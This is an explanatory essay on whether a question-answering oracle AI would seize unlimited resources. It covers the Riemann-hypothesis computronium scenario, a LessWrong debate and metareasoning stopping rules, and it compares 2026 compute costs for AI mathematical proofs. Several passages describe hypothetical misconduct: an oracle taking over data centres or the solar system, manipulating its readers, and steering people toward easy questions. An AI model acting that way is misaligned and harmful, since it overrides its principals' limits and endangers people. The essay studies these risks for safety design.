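# Would an Oracle AI Use Unlimited Resources? Bounded Answers, Satisficing and the Objections

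## What an oracle AI is and how the dispute about its resources began

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. It does not run factories, send emails or move money. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first suggested the name, according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about oracles for years. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic and an internet search engine as a partial one for general knowledge. The oracles in this dispute would answer questions in any field better than human experts do.

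An oracle AI appeals to people who worry about advanced AI because a machine that only answers questions seems easier to keep harmless than one that acts. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines various ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One danger is that a clever enough system could use its answers to manipulate whoever reads them.

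Working out an answer takes computers, electricity and time, and more of each will often make the answer a little better. The definition of an oracle restricts its output but not the resources it uses to produce that output. The dispute is over whether an oracle would stop once its answer was good enough or keep gathering hardware and energy for as long as it could.

### Utility, maximisers and satisficers

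Both sides borrow their vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An oracle's might simply assign 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Since an agent seldom knows what its action will lead to, it compares actions by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this oracle, an action that leads to a correct answer nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

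Suppose engineers ask such an oracle whether a bridge will survive a severe flood. It could answer at once, with a 90% chance of being right. It could run simulations for a day and raise the chance to 99%. Or it could take over every data centre on Earth and raise it to 99.99%. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and here a maximiser takes over the data centres, because 0.9999 is more than 0.99 and nothing else enters the sum. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option reaching a set threshold and does not look for the best. With a threshold of 0.95 it would settle for the day of simulations, provided it came across that option first. (The takeover passes the threshold too, which is one reason why the formal definition of satisficing matters.)

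The maximiser makes this absurd-looking choice because its utility function leaves out the owners of the data centres, the electricity bill and the engineers' deadline. If the function gave any of these enough weight, the maximiser would choose the day of simulations instead. Much of the dispute is about whether designers would ever leave such things out, and whether they could include them well enough to restrain the system reliably.

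All this assumes that the oracle has a goal, unlike a pocket calculator. Luke Muehlhauser's classification, as summarised in LessWrong's entry, separates oracles that pursue the goal of answering from systems that only compute an output from an input, and counts only the goal-directed ones as true AI. People disagree about whether a very capable oracle could work without a goal. The worry about unlimited resources is strongest for an oracle that chooses its actions by how much they improve its answers.

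### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

The best-known scenario of such a machine out of control involves the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann put forward this hypothesis in 1859. It states where the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was among the most famous open problems in mathematics until an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. In the scenario, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, which is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and humanity dies in the process.

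Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though the evidence is thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for building benevolent AI, that he had first heard the scenario from Minsky in slightly different words, adding "as I recall". In the 2003 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attributed to Minsky a version limited to Earth, in which the program takes over the planet's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* lists Minsky only as a possible source.

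Yudkowsky told the story to explain how to avoid such an outcome. He called it a "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards some goal wrecks a more important goal, and compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks. He saw two ways it could happen. In the first, the AI cares about people and is proving the hypothesis as a favour to somebody, but fails to foresee what dismantling the solar system would do to them. This did not worry him much, because the AI could check how much matter a plan would affect and examine the consequences more closely when the amount was large. He also argued that a system clever enough to convert a solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that if such blunders were a serious problem, smaller ones would show up in the laboratory first.

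The other way is for designers to make the proof the machine's ultimate goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take extraordinary stupidity. People who want a proof want it for further reasons. They want someone to be there to hear it, and they do not want it badly enough to kill the six billion people then alive. If the designers copy only "prove the hypothesis" into the machine, they leave out the reasons and limits that made the request sensible.

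Yudkowsky also observed that subtler forms of the same mistake were common, especially among people who hoped to control AI by building tools instead of minds. An oracle whose sole goal is to answer correctly looks like one of these subtler forms. The person asking wants the answer for some further purpose, such as building a safe bridge, but the machine would have no goal beyond the answer itself. He wrote that the extra fulfilment from converting the entire solar system may be extremely minor, but a machine whose goals give no weight to the way things are now would still prefer conversion. The bridge oracle went after the data centres for the same reason, even though they offered less than one extra percentage point.

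Bostrom took up the scenario thirteen years later in *Superintelligence*, and he was less reassuring. He used it to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", his term for an agent that turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal. The proof people wanted is harmless, but building the hardware to find it does the damage, and the matter converted into hardware includes the bodies of whoever once cared about the answer. He contrasted this with an AI that makes paperclips without end, where the product itself may do the damage. Bostrom then argued that simply giving an oracle the final goal of producing maximally accurate answers would be unsafe, both because of the Riemann scenario and because such an oracle would have a reason to make sure that people asked it easy questions.

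His argument concerns an agent with what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. He mostly assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but a satisficer does not reassure him, because the first plan it finds that passes its threshold might be the one a maximiser would choose. He does not claim that the failure is unavoidable, but he thinks people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have a solution than to find one. He also thinks that even goals with an obvious finish would not help by themselves, since the machine could never be completely sure that it had finished.

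### What happens when someone asks for 1+1

The argument about oracles in particular became an open dispute, on a small scale, on the forum LessWrong. On 27 January 2012, in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, Stuart_Armstrong (2012) asked readers to suggest questions that one could safely put to an oracle. He was asking on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. *Thinking inside the box*, of which he was the lead author, came out that June.

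Several readers thought he was asking about the wrong thing. One, grouchymusicologist, wrote that the choice of question mattered less than how anyone could be sure the oracle would not turn the planet into computronium to answer it. On this view, the only safe questions are those that people already know to be computationally manageable or that the oracle could easily prove unsolvable. Another commenter, Grognor, said that no question was safe, because any question would lead the machine to devote as many resources as possible to it, forever.

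A commenter called Humbug disagreed, using the simple example of asking an oracle for 1+1. Humbug wrote that this could hardly produce dangerous knowledge, and that it would be incredibly stupid to build something that takes over the universe to make sure of the result. James_Miller replied by asking what would happen if the question caused the oracle to devote every resource it could to looking for an inconsistency in the Peano axioms.

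The Peano axioms, named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, are a short list of rules from which the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers follows. In their modern form they state that zero is a number; that every number has a successor, the next number along; that zero is not the successor of anything; that no two numbers share a successor; and that whatever is true of zero, and passes from each number to its successor, is true of all numbers. Two further rules define addition. Adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of b to a gives the successor of a + b. Write S for "successor of", so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). The sum then takes two steps:

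1 + 1 = S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) = 2.

A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. If the Peano axioms contradicted one another, standard logic would allow a proof of any statement, including 1+1=3, and the derivation above would establish nothing. Mathematicians have found no contradiction, and hardly any expect one. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. Consistency proofs, such as Gerhard Gentzen's of 1936, rely on assumptions beyond those axioms, which can also be doubted. James_Miller had found that even a very simple sum could give a machine an endless task, because a machine that looks for a contradiction by checking one possible proof after another will never finish if there is none.

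Humbug granted that an oracle might do this if somebody designed it to for the sake of the thought experiment, but saw no sense in building one and doubted that anyone could. In Humbug's example, an oracle built by Apple would have many customers with many questions, so it could not use all its resources on the first question. It would also use no extra resources on answers that people already know to be correct with high probability. Humbug thought it unreasonable for a generally intelligent system to assume that people who ask for 1+1 want almost infinite certainty. A reasonable oracle, Humbug thought, would look for answers that it could reach in a reasonable time and that were very probably within 2–3% of the optimum.

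Humbug gave no calculation for that figure, and it suits some questions better than others. A delivery route can be 2% longer than the shortest one and still be good. A 2% margin of error isn't useful for 1+1 or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof with a gap doesn't prove the hypothesis. The point about customers is stronger, because time spent on one question leaves less for the next, and an oracle that takes this into account has a reason to stop.

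Whether the oracle counts it depends on what its designers specified. Humbug was describing what a sensible company would want, while James_Miller was asking what a machine might do, and the two can differ whenever the designers specify less than they mean. The oracle's intelligence does not settle the question either. Two years later, Bostrom answered a similar hope by saying that a superintelligent AI may fully understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. However, James_Miller only raised a possibility, and did not argue that a company selling answers would be likely to build such an oracle or would fail to notice that its first customer had waited all week for the answer 2.

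### Writing limits into the oracle

Bostrom's own proposal in *Superintelligence* partly supports each side. The oracle's goal would combine answering correctly with minimising its impact on the world, apart from the impact of accurate and non-manipulative answers. Under such a goal, the bridge oracle could still run its simulations for a day on its own hardware, but taking over the data centres would count heavily against it, however much that improved the answer.

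This gives designers a goal, but not yet a rule that a machine could follow. For example, it is unclear whether renting a computer or writing a helper program would count as a large impact. Bostrom warned that a measure of impact that differs from people's own standards would lead to bad trade-offs. He also suggested more definite limits, under which the oracle would use only designated resources, such as a stored snapshot of the internet, and no more than a fixed number of computational steps. People would then decide how much computation a question deserves, whereas Humbug's oracle decides for itself by judging when further work is no longer worthwhile. In Stuart_Armstrong's thread, a commenter called lavalamp thought that somebody had to define the limits explicitly in any case, either in each question or in the oracle's utility function.

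So we can't say whether an oracle would use unlimited resources without knowing more about it. We need to know whether it is scored on the chance that its answer is exactly right, the distance from the best possible answer, or how well it does with the hardware it already has. We also need to know which resources count against its score. If using time, electricity and other people's computers doesn't lower the score, even a tiny gain in accuracy is worth using more of them. The answer also depends on when the oracle stops, whether anything in its goal makes stopping better than checking once more, and whether the limit is set by the person asking, the designer or the oracle itself.

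## When a rational question-answerer stops thinking

Standard decision theory ignores the work of finding out which action is best. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped build the modern theory, pointed to this gap in 1967, in a passage quoted at the start of Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). In his example, someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from mathematics the bettor already knows, so a perfectly rational bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for that cost, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

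No real thinker could meet the standard anyway. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) calculated how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for contradictions by going through every combination of true and false. He imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Running since the Big Bang, it still could not have finished the combinations for 138 independent beliefs, so an oracle that insisted on such a check before answering would never answer.

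In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good named the unlimited standard "type I rationality" and proposed type II rationality as an alternative. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), he defined type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II oracle is still a maximiser, but it weighs the benefit of further thinking against the time and resources that thinking uses. Humbug's oracle, with its queue of customers, comes close to this idea.

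### What another minute of thinking is worth

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, described a patient in intensive care with breathing trouble. A computer estimates the probability that the patient has a certain condition, and the decision to give a costly treatment depends on the estimate. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz separated the value of the result from the harm of waiting for it. Subtracting the harm from the value gives a net value that rises, peaks and then falls as the computer keeps working. The computer should stop at the peak, even though its estimate would go on improving.

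If the patient in Horvitz's example suddenly gets worse, delay does more harm, so the computer should switch to a method that gives a rough estimate sooner but improves more slowly afterwards. Under severe time pressure, a stored rule of thumb can be more useful than any calculation.

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, developed a general account of metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in a decision from doing one step of thinking and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no available step has a positive value, the system stops and acts on the best answer it has. According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, the groundwork dates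 from the 1960s, when Howard worked out how to value information and Matheson saw that choosing what to compute was the same kind of decision problem. Russell and Wefald used the approach to guide a program's search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

A rational question-answerer has to consider the best way to continue because a step can be worthwhile without improving the answer at once. If the first hour of a simulation only sets it up, a system that compared each minute's improvement to the answer with the resources used in that minute would stop immediately.

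Liu (1999), summarizing Russell and Wefald's work in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, notes that thinking has no value if it cannot change the decision. An oracle that has reliably added 1 and 1 therefore has no reason to add them again. James_Miller's search for a contradiction in the Peano axioms is a harder case, because it has a tiny chance of changing the answer. A type II oracle would skip the search if the expected gain did not justify the computing resources, and with any realistic figures it would not.

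An oracle can follow such a rule only if it has an answer to give when it stops, and many programs produce nothing until they finish. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithms" for programs that one can interrupt at any point and still get a result, whose value depends on how long the program has run. One example is a route planner that keeps the best route found so far. By the time of Zilberstein's survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), researchers had a range of methods for managing such programs in fields where computing the optimal answer was infeasible or not worth the money.

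### The stopping rule

Let V be the value of a perfect answer, q(t) the quality of the answer after t minutes of thinking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c the cost of each minute. If the oracle stops at time t, the net value is

N(t) = V·q(t) − c·t.

The oracle should keep thinking while the next moment adds more value than it costs, and stop when the two are equal. That happens when V·q′(t) = c, where q′(t) is the rate at which the answer's quality is improving.

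To get a number out of this we need a curve for q. One of those that Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, used rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ).

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and τ (tau) sets the pace. Every τ minutes, the answer makes up about 63% of whatever distance still separates it from perfection. The rate of improvement is q′(t) = (1/τ)·e^(−t/τ), so the oracle should stop when

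(V/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = c.

Solving for t gives the stopping time, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

t* = τ·ln(V/(cτ)).

The quality at that point is 1 − cτ/V. If cτ is larger than V, thinking loses more value than it adds from the start, so the oracle should answer at once with whatever it has.

Suppose V = 100, τ = 10 minutes, and each minute of thinking subtracts 1 from the net value. After ten minutes the answer has reached 63% quality, and the eleventh minute adds about 3.5 to its value, so the oracle continues. After 23 minutes the answer has reached 90% quality, and another minute would add only 0.95, which is less than the 1 it would subtract, so the oracle stops. Other values give the following results.

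| Value of a perfect answer | Cost per minute | Stops after | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 23 minutes | 90% | 67 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 46 minutes | 99% | 94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 69 minutes | 99.9% | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | never | approaches 100% | approaches 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 92 minutes | 99.99% | 99,898 |

Thinking time grows only logarithmically, so making each minute ten times cheaper adds just 23 minutes, and making the answer a thousand times more valuable adds 69, whatever a minute costs. An oracle with a very important question and almost free computing would still finish the same afternoon.

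If thinking carries no penalty at all, the question-answerer never stops. The improvements shrink but never reach zero, so another minute is always worth taking. This doesn't depend on the particular curve. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a familiar piece of lore about rational choice, sometimes called Good's principle after the same I. J. Good. It says that one should never turn down free information, because it can only help or make no difference. By this principle, an oracle that treats thinking as free and sees any chance at all of a contradiction in arithmetic would have no reason to refuse James_Miller's endless search.

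### How much depends on the curve

The oracle would stop eventually on other curves too. Quality cannot exceed 1, so thinking can add at most V in total, and after V/c minutes the oracle would have spent more than a perfect answer is worth. With V = 100 and c = 1, an oracle that knows the curve in advance would never plan to think for more than 100 minutes.

Uncertainty loosens this limit a little. Suppose the oracle is looking for something that it has a 2% chance of finding in any given minute, however long it has already looked. If finding it is worth 100 and each minute of searching subtracts 1, the next minute always has an expected gain of 2, so it is always worth continuing. The search takes 50 minutes on average but has no fixed maximum, because the time already spent doesn't affect whether to continue. If the oracle is unsure whether the thing exists, each failure makes success less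 likely, and at some point it should give up.

How long the oracle thinks depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Horvitz and Breese also studied a slower curve, q(t) = 1 − 1/(k·t^a), where k and a are constants. With V included, its best stopping time is

t* = (aV/(kc))^(1/(a+1)).

With a = 1 and k = 0.1, each doubling of the thinking time after the first ten minutes halves the remaining error. If V = 100 and c = 1, the oracle stops after 32 minutes, at only 68% quality. If the answer is a thousand times as valuable, it thinks for 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. If the answer is a billion times as valuable, it thinks for almost two years, whereas on the exponential curve it would finish in under four hours. An oracle that eventually stops can therefore still think for a very long time, especially if its designers consider its questions enormously important.

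The stopping time also depends on how delay reduces the answer's value. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, delay takes away a share of the value instead of a fixed amount. If an answer loses 1% of its value every minute, an oracle on the exponential curve with τ = 10 stops after about 24 minutes whether V is 100 or 100 million, because a larger V increases the gain from more thinking and the loss from delay in the same proportion.

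A cost that stops growing is more troublesome. Suppose a data centre charges 1 per minute, up to a maximum of 20 per question. After twenty minutes further thinking is free, and the oracle is back in the bottomless case. Russell and Subramanian point out that, strictly speaking, no real situation has a constant cost per minute, because utility has a finite range and nobody can keep losing it indefinitely. They regard a constant cost as a useful approximation for fairly short times and small costs, but it is a poor guide to a machine that might run for centuries.

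### Deciding how long to decide

So far we have assumed that the oracle knows V, c and τ and can apply the formula without using any computation. In practice it would have to estimate them, and estimating takes thought. It would then have to decide how much to think about the estimates, which also takes thought, and so on.

A commenter in Stuart_Armstrong's thread raised a version of this problem after another reader suggested an energy limit. The commenter argued that the oracle would need a limit on the resources it used to answer, another on those it used to verify that it had kept to the first limit, another for verifying the verification, and so on up an "infinite tower of resource restrictions". Economists had earlier met the same difficulty when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes time and effort. John Conlisk discussed it in a 1996 survey, and Lipman made it the central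 problem of his paper.

In Lipman's example, someone must choose between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The chooser could test the number, but must first decide whether a test is worth the trouble and which method to use. Buying a book of algorithms might help with that, but then the chooser must decide whether to look for one. If we assume that the chooser picks the best method without effort, we are still assuming perfect rationality, now in the choice of method.

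Lipman's answer is to keep adding levels until there is nothing left to add. He proved that, as long as no single computation can reveal too much, there is always a set of options that includes every way of finding out more about the options in it. The chooser then takes whichever option looks best, although that impression may be badly mistaken. The economist modeling the choice constructs the levels, so the chooser does not have to work through them one by one.

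This removes the paradox that worried Savage, but it does not make anybody stop. Lipman's model allows procedures that compute forever. He considered capping the number of steps but found this artificial in many problems because "there should be time for one more computation". That is very close to the worry about oracles. In his model, as in the simple formula, stopping is attractive because there is a penalty for continuing. The philosophical discussion continued after his proof. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin, 2014) offered a new account of why it is rational to stop at some finite level, as people do every day.

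Engineers have mostly cut the regress short. Horvitz wrote in 1987 that designers would have to do this by limiting the effort spent on thinking about thinking, using experience or rules of thumb. In 1990 he and Breese included the time needed to work out when to stop as a constant in their formula. In one of their examples, working out when to stop takes a hundredth of a second and the thinking itself takes about nine seconds. The constant lowers the net value slightly but doesn't change the best thinking time.

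The reply in the LessWrong thread was that, for many kinds of search, an upper bound is trivial to compute. A chess program that looks six moves ahead, with at most 40 legal moves in each position, will reach at most 40^6 final positions, or about 4.1 billion, and its designer knows this before the program starts. A timer that cuts off the whole machine after an hour also limits any checking the machine does, so no further levels of checking are needed. Such a limit keeps resource use finite but may be wasteful. In the example with V = 100 and c = 1, an oracle that always used its full hour would end up with a net value of 40 instead of 67.

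Russell and Subramanian extended the argument by changing what the designer optimises. They thought it hopeless to demand the best possible deliberation for each decision, because finding it is often harder than the original problem. A chess program that always searches for the perfect move may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. They call such a program bounded-optimal because it does as well as any program could on that machine in those circumstances. It need not reason about how long to reason, because the designers can settle that beforehand.

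They proved which program is best for simple cases. If the designer has several procedures of known quality and running time, and each unit of delay reduces an answer's value by the same amount, the best program runs the one procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. Suppose a correct answer about the bridge is worth 100 and each day's delay subtracts 5. An immediate answer with a 90% chance of being right has a net value of 90, while a day of simulations with a 99% chance has a net value of 94. The oracle therefore runs the simulations, without needing to reason about how to choose between the two.

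The program still has to be found, and Russell and Subramanian expected that to be difficult outside simple cases. But the designers only have to search once, before the oracle answers anything, and can use the result for millions of questions. They can also leave part of the search to learning. Russell and Subramanian showed that a system that learns its procedures and estimates their quality from examples can, with high probability, come within a small margin of the best program. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a system that needs no such preparation. It predicts its further progress while working on a problem and uses the prediction to decide when to stop. Some developers now train language models to make a similar trade-off between accuracy and length of reasoning.

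So the regress makes it hard to stop at exactly the right moment, but it gives an oracle no reason to continue forever. The oracle would have a reason to continue if further thinking carried no penalty. Russell and Subramanian also designed a universal program, which runs a series of programs suited to longer and longer deadlines and always keeps an answer ready. They tested it on a model of a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. On a computer four times as fast, it was both faster and more accurate than programs designed for particular arrival rates. However, such a program cannot in general determine when to stop unless someone supplies information about how the value of an answer changes with time. This information could be a target quality, like the thresholds in Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or a signal that the deadline has come.

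In the simple model, any positive cost per minute is enough to make the oracle stop, so Humbug's expectation is right for an oracle whose objective includes one. The remaining dispute is whether designers will include such a cost and whether it will cover the right things. A cost on time alone would not have protected the data centres. If the oracle with V = 100 and c = 1 could take over enough hardware to think ten times as fast, it would finish in under five minutes instead of 23, and its net value would rise from 67 to 94.

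## What near-optimal answers and full proofs cost

The stopping formula gives very different thinking times for different curves, so the time an oracle needs depends heavily on how quickly answers to real questions improve. Humbug's 2–3% was in effect a guess about that rate. If an oracle can get that close to the best answer quickly, it has little to gain from taking over a data centre. Humbug's wording resembles a standard remark about the travelling salesman problem, that programs can find routes through millions of cities in a reasonable time, and that these routes are very probably within 2–3% of the shortest.

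### A route that is 2% too long

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distance between each pair of cities. Twenty cities allow about 61 quadrillion routes, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless as the list grows.

In 1973 Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs published a much quicker method. It starts with any complete route, removes a few links and reconnects the pieces differently. If the new route is shorter, the method keeps it and repeats the process on it, stopping when it can find no more improvements of this kind. The result may not be the shortest route, because reaching that one might require changing many links at once. Computer scientists call this a heuristic, a method that usually gives a good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

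David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch published tests of the method on random maps in 1997. The Lin–Kernighan routes were about 2% longer than a calculated lower limit on the length of any route, so they were at most about 2% longer than the best route. A map of 100,000 cities took a few minutes on a workstation of the time. Humbug's figure is therefore about right for this problem.

Proving that a route is the shortest takes far more work than finding a near-optimal one, because the program has to rule out all the others. Concorde, a program written to do this, calculates lower limits for whole groups of routes and discards any group that cannot contain a shorter route than the best found so far. One of its largest tests had 85,900 points and came from chip design at Bell Labs in the late 1980s. According to Concorde's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the shortest route is 142,382,641 units long. The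 calculation ran from February 2005 to April 2006 on clusters of machines when they were otherwise free. Concorde's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* gives the total as about 136 years of work for a single processor.

If a heuristic needs five minutes for a map of that size, the proof took about 14 million times as long, and the extra work could shorten the route by only about 2% and may not have shortened it at all. Keld Helsgaun's refined version of the Lin–Kernighan method has produced a route of optimal length, but a heuristic can't establish that nothing shorter exists. An oracle could stop within minutes if it only had to supply a good route, but would need the 136 processor-years to be certain it had the shortest.

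Even that is a modest amount of computing compared with the Riemann scenario. At five cents per processor-hour, it would cost about $60,000, which might be worth paying if a factory's machines follow the same route all year.

### Problems where 3% is out of reach

Getting close to the best answer doesn't always take so little computation. The problem MAX-3SAT starts with variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each clause has three parts, about three different variables, and holds if at least one part is right. The task is to choose values that make as many clauses as possible hold.

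Setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 87.5%. A clause fails only if all three of its parts come out wrong, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A simple program can guarantee at least that share by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that would satisfy more clauses on average if the remaining variables were set by coin flips.

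In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that no fast program can guarantee to satisfy any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8, even for lists in which some choice of values would satisfy every clause. Suppose a list has 1,000 clauses that can all be satisfied together. Choosing values by coin flip will satisfy about 875 of them, but an answer within 3% of the optimum must satisfy at least 970, which no fast program can do for every such list.

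Håstad's proof assumes that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Fast" here also means in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

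The theorem is about the hardest lists, and many lists that come up in practice are much easier. Engineers routinely solve similar problems with thousands of variables when they check chip designs. But on the hard lists, more hardware doesn't help much. Each extra variable doubles the work for a program that tries every combination of true and false, so a computer 10^50 times as powerful could handle only 166 more variables in the same time. Cleverer programs do better, but their work probably still grows exponentially. Under the stronger assumption that solving such lists exactly takes exponential time, a 2008 result by Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz implies that beating 7/8 takes nearly exponential time.

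The maximum clique problem is worse still. A clique is a group of people in a network who all know one another, and the task is to find the largest. Naming a single person is always a valid answer, though a useless one. Håstad proved in 1996 that fast programs cannot guarantee to do much better than this. He needed a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, one that also covers programs that make random choices but never give a wrong answer. David Zuckerman showed ten years later that P ≠ NP is enough. To give an idea of the scale, the theorem concerns gaps like the one between a network of a million people with a clique of 250,000 and another whose largest clique has four members. A fast program cannot reliably tell such networks apart. (Strictly, the theorem describes what happens as networks keep growing, so the figures for a million people are only an illustration.)

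Even the travelling salesman problem becomes this hard if arbitrary ticket prices replace distances. Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can then guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the cheapest. For distances on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that a polynomial-time program can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. Humbug's 2–3% therefore depends on the geometry of maps and does not carry over to difficult questions in general.

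AI systems settled many open problems in 2026, but a better algorithm could not overturn Håstad's results without also proving that P = NP. That question was still open on 25 November 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a prediction market on it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Traders put the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction. If P and NP are proved to differ, Håstad's results will no longer depend on an assumption.

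An oracle penalised for the computation it uses would stop early on such questions and give a mediocre answer. Without that penalty, it would have a use for any amount of hardware on a hard MAX-3SAT problem, although each new data centre would improve the answer very little.

### What proofs cost in 2026

No shortcut produces something 97% as good as a proof. Finding a proof requires the whole search, usually without knowing whether it will succeed. Checking a proof takes much less work if someone has written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole November proof in under 28 minutes.

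The best figures for the resources a search uses come from the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

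According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (the short pieces of text a language model writes in), or very roughly 100 billion words. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

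Executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run. The other 170 billion tokens also count toward the cost of finding a famous proof, because failed searches have to be paid for too.

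The prize would not have covered the cost, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. The company had launched the effort to find out what its new model could do, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. In the stopping formula, the value of the answer came from what the company's staff wanted, and nobody could have worked it out from the mathematics.

An easier question concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that this fluid can also break down, even without an outside force. That took about 5,000 hours of agent time, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

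Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 took even less computation, although it did not succeed. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which were other copies of the model. Two of them developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to these, 30 tried to find new ones and failed, and most of the rest checked the arguments. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,200 of the Navier–Stokes total.

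Claude did not prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. So a failed search for a proof can still produce something useful. However, the percentage doesn't measure how close anyone is to a full proof. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to one, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

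Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files. The length is a poor measure of how hard the proof was to find, because five days later Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. For comparison, Anthropic reported that Claude took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which human mathematicians had proved in the 1990s.

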